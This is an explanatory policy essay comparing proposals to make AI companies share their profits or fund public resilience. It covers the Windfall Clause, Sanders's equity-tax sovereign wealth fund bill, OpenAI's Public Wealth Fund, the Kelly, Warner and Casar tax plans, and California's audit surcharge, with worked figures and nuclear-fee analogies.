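The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) worked out the details, and a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) followed. They define a windfall as profit so large that no company could earn it without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. A company would bind itself well before it had any serious prospect of such profit. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for instance by retraining people who had lost their jobs to AI.

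The amount owed depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, as in an income tax. The table shows the calculation for the researchers' example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Bracket in dollars | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
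|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $268 billion | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $26.8 trillion | None | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. At a world output of $120 trillion, payments would start at $120 billion of profit, and a company with $200 billion in profit would owe $800 million, or 0.4%. The brackets are preliminary, but unlike most of the numbers in AI law, they grow with the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth don't make them outdated.

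### Why the promise is cheap only if made early

A company gives up little by signing while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion by 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year forever. They discount future payments at about 10% a year, because money due decades from now is worth much less today, and estimate the expected cost of signing at $649 million. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, which is still about twice the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year.

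This also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests. Courts generally defer to directors on donations and judge their decisions by what they could have expected at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been an absurd amount to pay him for 2005 if anyone had foreseen it.

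By the same reasoning, the promise becomes expensive once a windfall looks plausible. If the chance of a windfall were 10% and the payments began in 15 years, the expected cost would be about $130 billion. Directors would struggle to defend that as an ordinary donation, so the companies most likely to owe money have the strongest reason not to sign.

No AI company is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page still described it as a proposed mechanism as of the page's last update in May 2025.

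### Enforcement, profit shifting and control of the money

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a signatory could avoid paying through loopholes or clever accounting. The brackets create one such loophole. If the company in their example split into two, each earning $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe $44.6 billion instead of $488 billion. A careful contract would count affiliates as one company, but it would also have to address profits booked in a subsidiary that never signed, and companies that lower their reported profits by spending on research.

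Someone also has to be able to enforce the contract against what might by then be the richest company in the world. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, warns that a court might award damages rather than order the company to keep its promise. It recommends promising a unique class of shares instead of cash. Since nobody could buy those shares elsewhere, a court would be more likely to make the company issue them.

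Investors might also prefer a rival that hasn't signed the clause. This would be a serious problem in the top bracket, where a project returning 20% before tax would return only about 8% after the 21% federal tax and the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of capital for internet software companies at about 10%, so investors would reject the project. However, the top bracket begins at a tenth of world output, and other problems would be more urgent than the cost of capital for a company that large.

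Who should control the spending is also disputed. In the discussion under *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, one commenter objects that the clause moves control of a huge sum from outside investors to the chief executive. Another replies that the company could pay an independent trust, or let shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. A trust would answer the complaint about the chief executive, but somebody would still have to choose the trustees. O'Keefe and colleagues want accountable distributors whose spending people see as fair, but admit that work on how to arrange this is at an early stage.

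Many critics would rather tax the windfall, because elected governments already have a procedure for deciding how to spend money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and because it could send money abroad, which national taxes rarely do. No company is known to have signed the clause in seven years, which weakens the claim that companies are easier to persuade than legislatures.

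### Which companies the Sanders bill covers

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would put into practice a proposal by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their paper *Sharing the Algorithm* argues that the public should own part of a technology built on its writing, art and conversations.

The bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, counting affiliates together. Gross receipts are roughly sales before costs, so a company can be covered while losing money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is hostile to the bill but calls the use of gross receipts savvy. A company whose annual AI sales rise from $199 million to $201 million goes from owing nothing to owing half of itself. The $200 million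 threshold isn't indexed to inflation or to the industry's growth, so more companies would cross it each year.

The bill defines AI business to include data centres, computing hardware such as chips, advanced robotics and "AI services". It therefore covers chip makers and manufacturers of industrial robots as well as chatbot developers.

The bill's definition of AI services covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. Every year the Treasury Secretary, working with the Commerce Secretary, would have to adjust this threshold for better training methods, so that it stayed equivalent to 10^25 operations at the time of enactment. The threshold could therefore fall, unlike the FRONTIER Act's. After two years it would be anywhere from 2.3 x 10^24 to 1.2 x 10^23 operations, depending on which estimate of efficiency gains the Treasury Secretary chose.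 The choice would matter most for developers that rent all their computing, because the bill covers large data-centre operators and chip makers whatever the threshold.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. Google's AI company, for example, could not share directors with its advertising company, lend it money or own shares in it. Ninety days looks far too short for a separation on that scale.

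### Half of each company or a third

The government would end up with half of a company's shares, though some descriptions could be read differently. For example, The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* refers to a transfer of equity equal to 50% of a company's outstanding ownership interests. Read literally, this means a company with 100 shares would issue 50 new ones, and the government would own 50 of 150, or a third.

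The bill sets the tax at whatever amount leaves the Treasury holding 50% of all outstanding equity immediately after payment, and requires the company to pay entirely in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares must therefore issue another 100, which gives the Treasury 100 of 200 shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the Treasury's stake is worth $500 billion, rather than the $333 billion it would be worth if the company issued only 50 new shares. The existing owners keep all their shares, but each share is worth half as much.

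Sanders's description of the tax as one-time is only partly right, because whenever a covered company later issues shares, including to its employees, it must issue an equal number to the Treasury. If it sells $10 billion of new shares to investors, about $5 billion of value passes from its existing private owners to the government. A company that needs money for chips therefore has a strong reason to borrow rather than sell shares.

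### The fund and the payments to citizens

The shares would go into a fund run by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and place representatives on company boards. With exactly half the votes, it could block a decision but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

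The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to approve the money. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. The payment figure is right if Congress spends all of the money on payments, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

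It is less clear where the cash would come from, a question Fortune (2026) also raises. To pay the fund $350 billion a year in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private owners would receive the other half. If dividends were 1% of the companies' value, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

Selling shares could cover the difference. The bill doesn't require sales, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. That seems too hopeful, because a fund that sold 4% of its holdings every year would go from owning half of each company to owning a third in about ten years.

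Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but if their value halved, the yearly payment would fall to about $515, and families who had come to rely on it would have less income.

### The legal and economic objections

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect opponents to argue that the tax is a taking, a seizure of property for which the Constitution requires fair payment. If a court agreed, the government would have to buy what the bill is designed to get for free. Courts are more likely to find a taking when a charge falls on a particular owner, requires a particular piece of property or serves a particular purpose. The bill covers a whole class of companies, which helps its defenders, but it requires a specific asset and sends it to a dedicated fund.

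Supporters of a tax paid in company shares rely most on a 1929 US Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision shows that a tax need not be paid in cash. But a share, unlike an oyster shell, carries votes and a permanent claim on profit, so whether the precedent extends to shares is open to dispute.

Opponents could also call it a "direct tax". Congress must divide such taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies concentrated in a few states. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that nobody knows how far this requirement extends. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality.

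The main economic objection is that people will invest less in companies if the government takes half. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede this, but think the harms of AI outweigh the delay that lower investment would cause. In theory, a one-time, unexpected levy on existing shares would do little damage, because the money is already invested. The charge on later share issues undermines that defence, and so does the possibility of another levy. *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, an analysis by Windfall Trust, an organisation that studies how to share AI wealth, describes the fear that once a government has taken shares, investors may leave before it does so again.

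Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. To prevent this, the bill would in many cases treat a foreign company that takes over a covered one as American, for example if the covered company's former shareholders own more than half of the foreign company. A company with substantial business in its new home country could be exempt. The rule would also have little effect on founders who start their next company abroad, where an American order to issue shares is hard to enforce.

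Ownership also gives the government conflicting interests. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points out that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies. As half-owner, it would lose money whenever a safety rule cut their profits. The bill addresses this by making the commission independent, making its voting record public, and requiring it to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency. Its board representatives could put those goals ahead of profit without fear of lawsuits. This is a reasonable answer on safety, but the more often they did so, the less the shares would be worth and the smaller the payments would be. Supporters of a compute tax face a similar choice between slowing AI and raising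 money from it.

American Action Forum adds that one owner would have representatives on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating those companies, but representatives with identical instructions could vote alike without coordinating.

DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds hold revenue from resources that those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a more concrete example, a settlement approved by a judge in 2025 that gave people harmed by Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, a 23% stake in it. The settlement supports compensating people in shares, but it resolved claims against one company. The bill would charge every covered company without proof that it had harmed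 anyone.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses in early January 2027, but Sanders could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democratic majorities would improve its chances.

### Who pays into OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

Two months before Sanders's bill, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory". The fund would invest both in AI companies and in the wider group of firms that use AI. This makes it safer than Sanders's fund in one respect, because it would still receive a share of the profits if competition pushed down the price of AI and the profits went to banks and retailers that use it.

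The proposal doesn't settle who pays. In the passage quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to "seed the Fund". This detail matters most because the fund could be either a charge on AI companies or a subsidy to them. If the companies donate shares, their owners pay. If the Treasury buys 5% of a $1 trillion company at the market price, taxpayers pay $50 billion, or about $147 per US resident, for a stake that politicians could present as a gift. The government's stake of nearly 10% in the chip maker Intel was closer to a purchase, since the government received it by converting $11.1 billion of public funding into shares.

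Later reports point towards donations of shares. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about OpenAI giving the US government a 5% stake. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other developers do the same. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks in June. President Trump has said he likes the idea of public ownership, but the Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July.

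A donation of 5% would be far smaller than Sanders's tax. A company worth $1 trillion would donate $50 billion of shares, and paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $7. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspect that the companies would want light regulation in return, and warn that the shares might carry no voting rights. They are defending their own plan against a rival, but their suspicion is fair, because a company negotiating a gift to its regulator has an obvious reason to ask for something.

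### What these claims avoid and what they lose

Claims on profits and shares need far less measurement than a compute levy. The Windfall Clause depends only on a company's profit and world output, so nobody has to determine whether the company trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, or how much of its computing went to inference. Sanders's bill still requires some measurement because it uses a compute threshold to define AI services, but the amount owed doesn't depend on the number of operations performed. Share claims also make it less useful to move profits to low-tax countries, since a stake in the parent company reflects what it earns in any country.

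They also avoid taxing an input, so a hospital that runs an AI model pays no extra charge for computing. But a half share of everything takes half of the ordinary return on investment as well as half of any windfall, so it isn't quite the tax on unusually high profits that Korinek and Lockwood prefer.

The drawback is that the money comes late or not at all. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and pays 40% of any profit as dividends, while world output is $120 trillion.

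| Company's yearly profit | Compute levy at 10% of cost | Windfall Clause | Dividends on a half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $3.8 billion | $100 billion |

The compute levy collects money from the first year, but its revenue barely grows if the company succeeds. A half share in the company pays far more in that case. The government could sell some of its shares before the company made any profit, but only at the price investors would pay for a company that the government half owned.

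This delay matters most if AI replaces workers without making its developers rich. Fierce competition could drive the price of AI down to the cost of running it, so customers would gain while the workers replaced by AI lost their wages. A levy on computing would still raise money then, but the Windfall Clause would pay nothing, and Sanders's fund would own half of many companies with little profit to share.

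## Charges earmarked for public resilience

Earmarking means reserving the revenue from a tax or fee for a stated purpose. Several American politicians want to earmark charges on AI for what amounts to public resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm or disruption caused by AI. Most of the money would go to workers, and much less to oversight or to defences against cyber and biological attacks.

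| Proposal | Who pays, and on what | Published rate | What it would fund | Revenue estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | The largest technology companies, on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | 5% on advertising, 50% on excess profits, none for usage | Training, unemployment benefits, small businesses | None |
| Sen. Mark Warner's data-centre tax | Data centres, with no base specified | None | Retraining near new data centres | None |
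| Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Large AI companies, on token value or AI revenue | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less | Public jobs | None |
| California's audit surcharge | AI companies, on the fees they pay auditors | None | CalCompute, a public computing service | None |

### Kelly's fund and Warner's tax

The AI Horizon Fund first appeared in Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America*, a policy roadmap from September 2025. It would have paid for worker training and for power and water infrastructure. Kelly set no rate and only suggested what to charge for, such as heavy use of power, water and land, profits from AI-driven advertising, or windfalls. In March 2026, Kelly was still focused on the electricity grid. Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026) describes a speech in which he said data-centre companies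 should pay for grid upgrades that would otherwise raise household bills.

Kelly's bill, introduced on 24 September 2026, focuses on workers. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid to the Treasury over time. The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks and fund paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgement and contact. Kelly's office didn't immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise, and the bill had no co-sponsors. The two known tax rates come from CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

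A worker who lost a job paying $1,000 a week would get $750 a week under the bill. If existing benefits covered $400 of that, the fund would add $350 a week, or $9,100 over 26 weeks. At that amount per worker, $30 billion would pay for about 3.3 million workers. Kelly's roadmap cites a forecast of 12 million job transitions by 2030. In the March speech, Kelly spoke of 12 million unemployed people, which is a much worse outcome, since many people who change jobs are never out of work.

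The advance also has to be repaid, and the advertising tax alone would need to cover $600 billion of sales to do that, with nothing left for programmes. The excess-profits tax may raise little at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, according to Ramzanali. Much of the fund's early revenue would therefore probably come from advertising by companies like Google and Meta, a business only loosely connected to AI risk.

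Warner's idea is much less developed. Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining* reports that he proposes taxing data centres and spending the money on nearby training, such as for new nurses. He had considered charging chip makers, AI developers or big users such as banks, but called data centres "the easiest place to extract the pound of flesh". His July bill to end a tax write-off for data centres is separate.

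Spending the money locally gives a community a reason to accept a data centre, which is part of Warner's case against a moratorium on new ones. But it doesn't direct the money to the places where jobs are lost. One of Warner's examples is a large law firm that stopped hiring first-year associates, and the graduates it would have hired may live hundreds of miles from the nearest taxed data centre.

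Warner also cites an official estimate that Virginia's tax incentives for data centres cost state and local governments nearly $2 billion a year. That is more than Salinas's electricity tax would raise nationwide. Virginia could therefore fund a substantial training budget without a new tax by ending these incentives.

### Casar's jobs programme

Rep. Greg Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, would pay for jobs directly. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a Work Protection Administration that would give grants for building housing, modernising infrastructure, and child and elder care. All the revenue would go into a trust fund, according to the bill tracker PRIA. The bill would also direct $20 million a year to official statistics on AI's effects.

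iProUP's *EE.UU. prepara un impuesto a la IA* (2026), an Argentine news report, gives the starting rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue, rising automatically if unemployment goes above 5%. Both are percentages of value, so the tax doesn't become heavier as tokens get cheaper.

The company owes whichever tax is higher. Suppose it earns $10 billion from AI subscriptions, but the tokens its customers use would be worth $18 billion at its normal prices. The revenue tax would be $300 million and the token tax $360 million, so it would owe $360 million. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar says this rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

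Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because the developer may sell nothing. The company that runs the model pays, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. This would be easy to identify if a company dismissed 200 clerks after installing a model, but much harder if it never hired them in the first place. A start-up built around AI might have no earlier workforce to compare.

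Senator Ruben Gallego's October 2026 plan has a similar aim but a simpler tax. It would put a 10% tax on data-centre revenue and spend the money on public works, according to *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. A data centre with a 30% profit margin would lose a third of its profit to the tax.

### The surcharge for CalCompute

In the November recommendations on AI safety, California's advisers proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay independent auditors. The public accounts don't give a percentage for the surcharge, which would help fund CalCompute. Jefferson Public Radio describes CalCompute as a public cloud meant to give people fairer access to AI. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding it during the campaign.

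A surcharge on audit fees would have to be large to buy much computing. If ten companies each paid $5 million for audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 2.5 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 285 chips continuously. A single training run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours.

A surcharge on audit fees would discourage the thorough audits that the state wants. A company that pays for six weeks of testing instead of three would pay twice the surcharge. Making audits compulsory would stop companies from skipping them but not from looking for the cheapest acceptable one. A fixed yearly licence fee would raise the same money without this incentive. One advantage of the surcharge is that companies with more complicated or dangerous models would probably need more auditing and so would pay more.

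### Why AI developers rather than taxpayers

The usual argument for these charges is that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. A company will take more risk if it expects other people to pay for the damage its model causes. Courts can partly correct this by making the company pay damages afterwards, but a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. A charge collected in advance at least pays for prevention.

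The proposed taxes fit this argument poorly, for the same reason that a charge per operation does. Under Casar's bill, two companies with equal revenue would owe the same amount even if one kept its models under tight control and the other let them escape.

Kelly relies more on fairness, arguing that companies with enormous profits depend on public infrastructure and trained workers. Ramzanali adds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, two and a half times the advance Kelly wants for the fund. Those breaks cover far more than AI. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a former White House official who sat on California's expert panel, as supporting the bill because "the cost doesn't fall on workers alone".

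Steady funding is a stronger reason to earmark than either of these. A regulator can't recruit specialists for five years if its budget may disappear after one. Kelly's roadmap would put the fund's spending outside the yearly budget process. It notes that past programmes for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade were often underfunded.

An earmark doesn't guarantee that total spending on its purpose rises. If a legislature already spends $100 million a year on retraining, and a new tax raises $60 million for the same purpose, it can cut its own contribution to $40 million without changing the total and spend the savings elsewhere. Pennsylvania House Democrats, who want to copy Maryland's tax on digital advertising, say it has raised more than $170 million and funds public education. That figure shows that a state can collect such a tax, but not how much more Maryland's schools received than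 they would have without it.

### Defences that markets undersupply

Some protection against AI misuse is a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they paid for it. Suppose fixing a flaw in a free software package costs $10 million and would save 1,000 hospitals $50,000 each. The fix is worth $50 million in total, but no hospital has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. The same problem affects early detection of a new disease, which helps everyone who avoids infection.

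This argument justifies funding the repair collectively, which an ordinary tax could do. Justifying a charge on AI developers in particular also requires the other argument, that AI makes such attacks easier.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, included resilience among seven areas for government action. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues define the aim as speeding up technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruptions. Technologies that fit this definition include tools that find and repair software flaws, wastewater testing for unknown pathogens, and better protective equipment.

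Fist and colleagues want policies that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared. Defences like these would be useful regardless, because criminals already attack hospitals' computers and epidemics occur naturally. But Fist and colleagues also want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, which counts against paying for the defences with a tax on every token. A levy on profits, or a fee to cover the cost of oversight, would fit their criteria better.

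None of the four proposals is known to reserve a specific sum for cyber or biological defence. Kelly's roadmap comes closest, because it suggests the fund could support government agencies that test AI products for misuse before release. National laboratories with experience of sensitive work could take part. The published descriptions of the 2026 bill emphasise workers instead. CalCompute might help outside researchers study AI safety by making computing cheaper, but this isn't itself a defence measure.

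### Whether revenue rises with need

Casar's bill is designed to raise more money when more people are out of work. Casar argues that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. In that case, the tax would bring in more because both its base and its rate would increase. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, expects it to raise little if the predicted job losses don't come.

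A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue raises $3 billion, which pays for 50,000 public jobs at $60,000 each. That is too few to offset even a one-point rise in American unemployment, which is roughly 1.7 million people. Employing all of them would cost $102 billion, more than the entire revenue being taxed. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion, a tax of about 10% would cover that cost. The plan therefore works best if AI companies have very high revenue while people lose their jobs, and much less well if competition keeps AI prices low.

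The unemployment rate is also an imprecise trigger. iProUP asks how the government would determine how much unemployment AI had caused. The bill mostly avoids that question by using the official rate for the whole economy. That rate is easy to apply, but it would raise the tax on AI companies even in a recession caused by a banking crisis. The rate would also miss a translator who loses a good job and takes a worse one, because that person still counts as employed.

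Timing is also a problem, because the rate of the charge rises only after unemployment does, and a new housing programme can't hire thousands of people in a week. Kelly's advance deals with this better because it provides money at the start. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed changing unemployment benefits instead. Under a separate bill that CBS News describes, people could receive benefits for 52 weeks, twice the current maximum, once unemployment reached 8.5%. The government could borrow to pay for this in a bad year without waiting for revenue from AI.

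Unlike a jobs programme, defences against attacks need funding before a crisis. A country has to build its disease monitoring before an epidemic, perhaps while unemployment is low and Casar's tax is at its minimum. A tax tied to unemployment would therefore be a poor way to fund it. A constant fee, or a reserve built up in quiet years, would work better.

### Depending on the industry

A fund that spends AI revenue creates much the same conflict of interest as a government stake in AI companies. Suppose a 3% tax pays for 100,000 public jobs, and a regulator considers suspending a model that brings in a fifth of the taxed sales. The programme could lose the funding for 20,000 jobs. The officials running it, the workers and their representatives in Congress would all have reason to oppose the suspension, even if the model was dangerous. Roll Call notes that Kelly's fund would likewise depend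 on high company profits.

Kelly's roadmap calls for insulating the fund from short-term business pressure, but the fund would also take guidance from industry. Industry influence is a more direct problem in California, where Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want more work from them. The November recommendations would revoke the licences of auditors who weren't independent enough, and suggest that the state could assign auditors itself. Assigning auditors would probably do more for independence than changing who pays, since a company that can't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one with more work.

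American nuclear regulation has been funded roughly this way for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends a little over $900 million a year and by law recovers most of that from the companies it regulates. In the mid-2020s, companies paid around $5 million a year for each of about 94 operating reactors, and these fees together covered about half of the commission's budget. Companies also paid around $300 an hour for staff to review applications and carry out inspections.

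Congress first approves the commission's budget, and the commission then sets fees to recover the cost. If electricity prices double, the reactors' owners earn more, but the commission's budget stays the same. Casar's and Kelly's plans instead set the tax rate first, so the money available depends on how the industry does.

An AI regulator could copy the nuclear method. If the regulator cost $100 million a year and 15 developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $6.7 million, or 5% of the chip cost of one training run at 10^26 operations. If a lower compute threshold raised the number of developers to 50, each would pay $2 million. The largest companies would pay less, but a developer training at 10^25 operations would owe 14% of the chip cost of its run, and the regulator would have more models to examine. Charging each developer by the hour for the work it caused would be fairer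 to small developers.

When nuclear reactors close, fewer are left to share the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fixed costs, and in 2019 Congress limited how far the yearly reactor fee could rise. Fee-funded AI oversight would face the same problem if a few companies bought up the rest.

A separate nuclear charge shows how an earmark can fail even when it raises the money. From 1983 to 2014, reactor owners paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards the disposal of used fuel. Near the end, the charge raised about $750 million a year. A federal appeals court then ordered the government to stop collecting it because officials couldn't justify the amount without a workable disposal plan. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent site for its power plants' used fuel. A trust fund for AI defences could also accumulate money for years if no agency had the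 authority and staff to spend it.

The opposite failure is a tax base that shrinks while the need remains. The Universal Service Fund subsidises telephone and internet access, largely through a percentage charge on long-distance and international phone revenue. As that revenue fell, the percentage rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 30% in the 2020s. Axios' *Republicans make moves on taxing Big Tech for broadband* (2021) describes a Senate bill to study charging companies like Google and Netflix as well. Kelly and other senators later revived the idea, according to Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Wicker, Young, Kelly Reintroduce Bill to Explore Collecting USF Contributions*. Ramzanali lists expanding the fund's base among the ways to tax AI.
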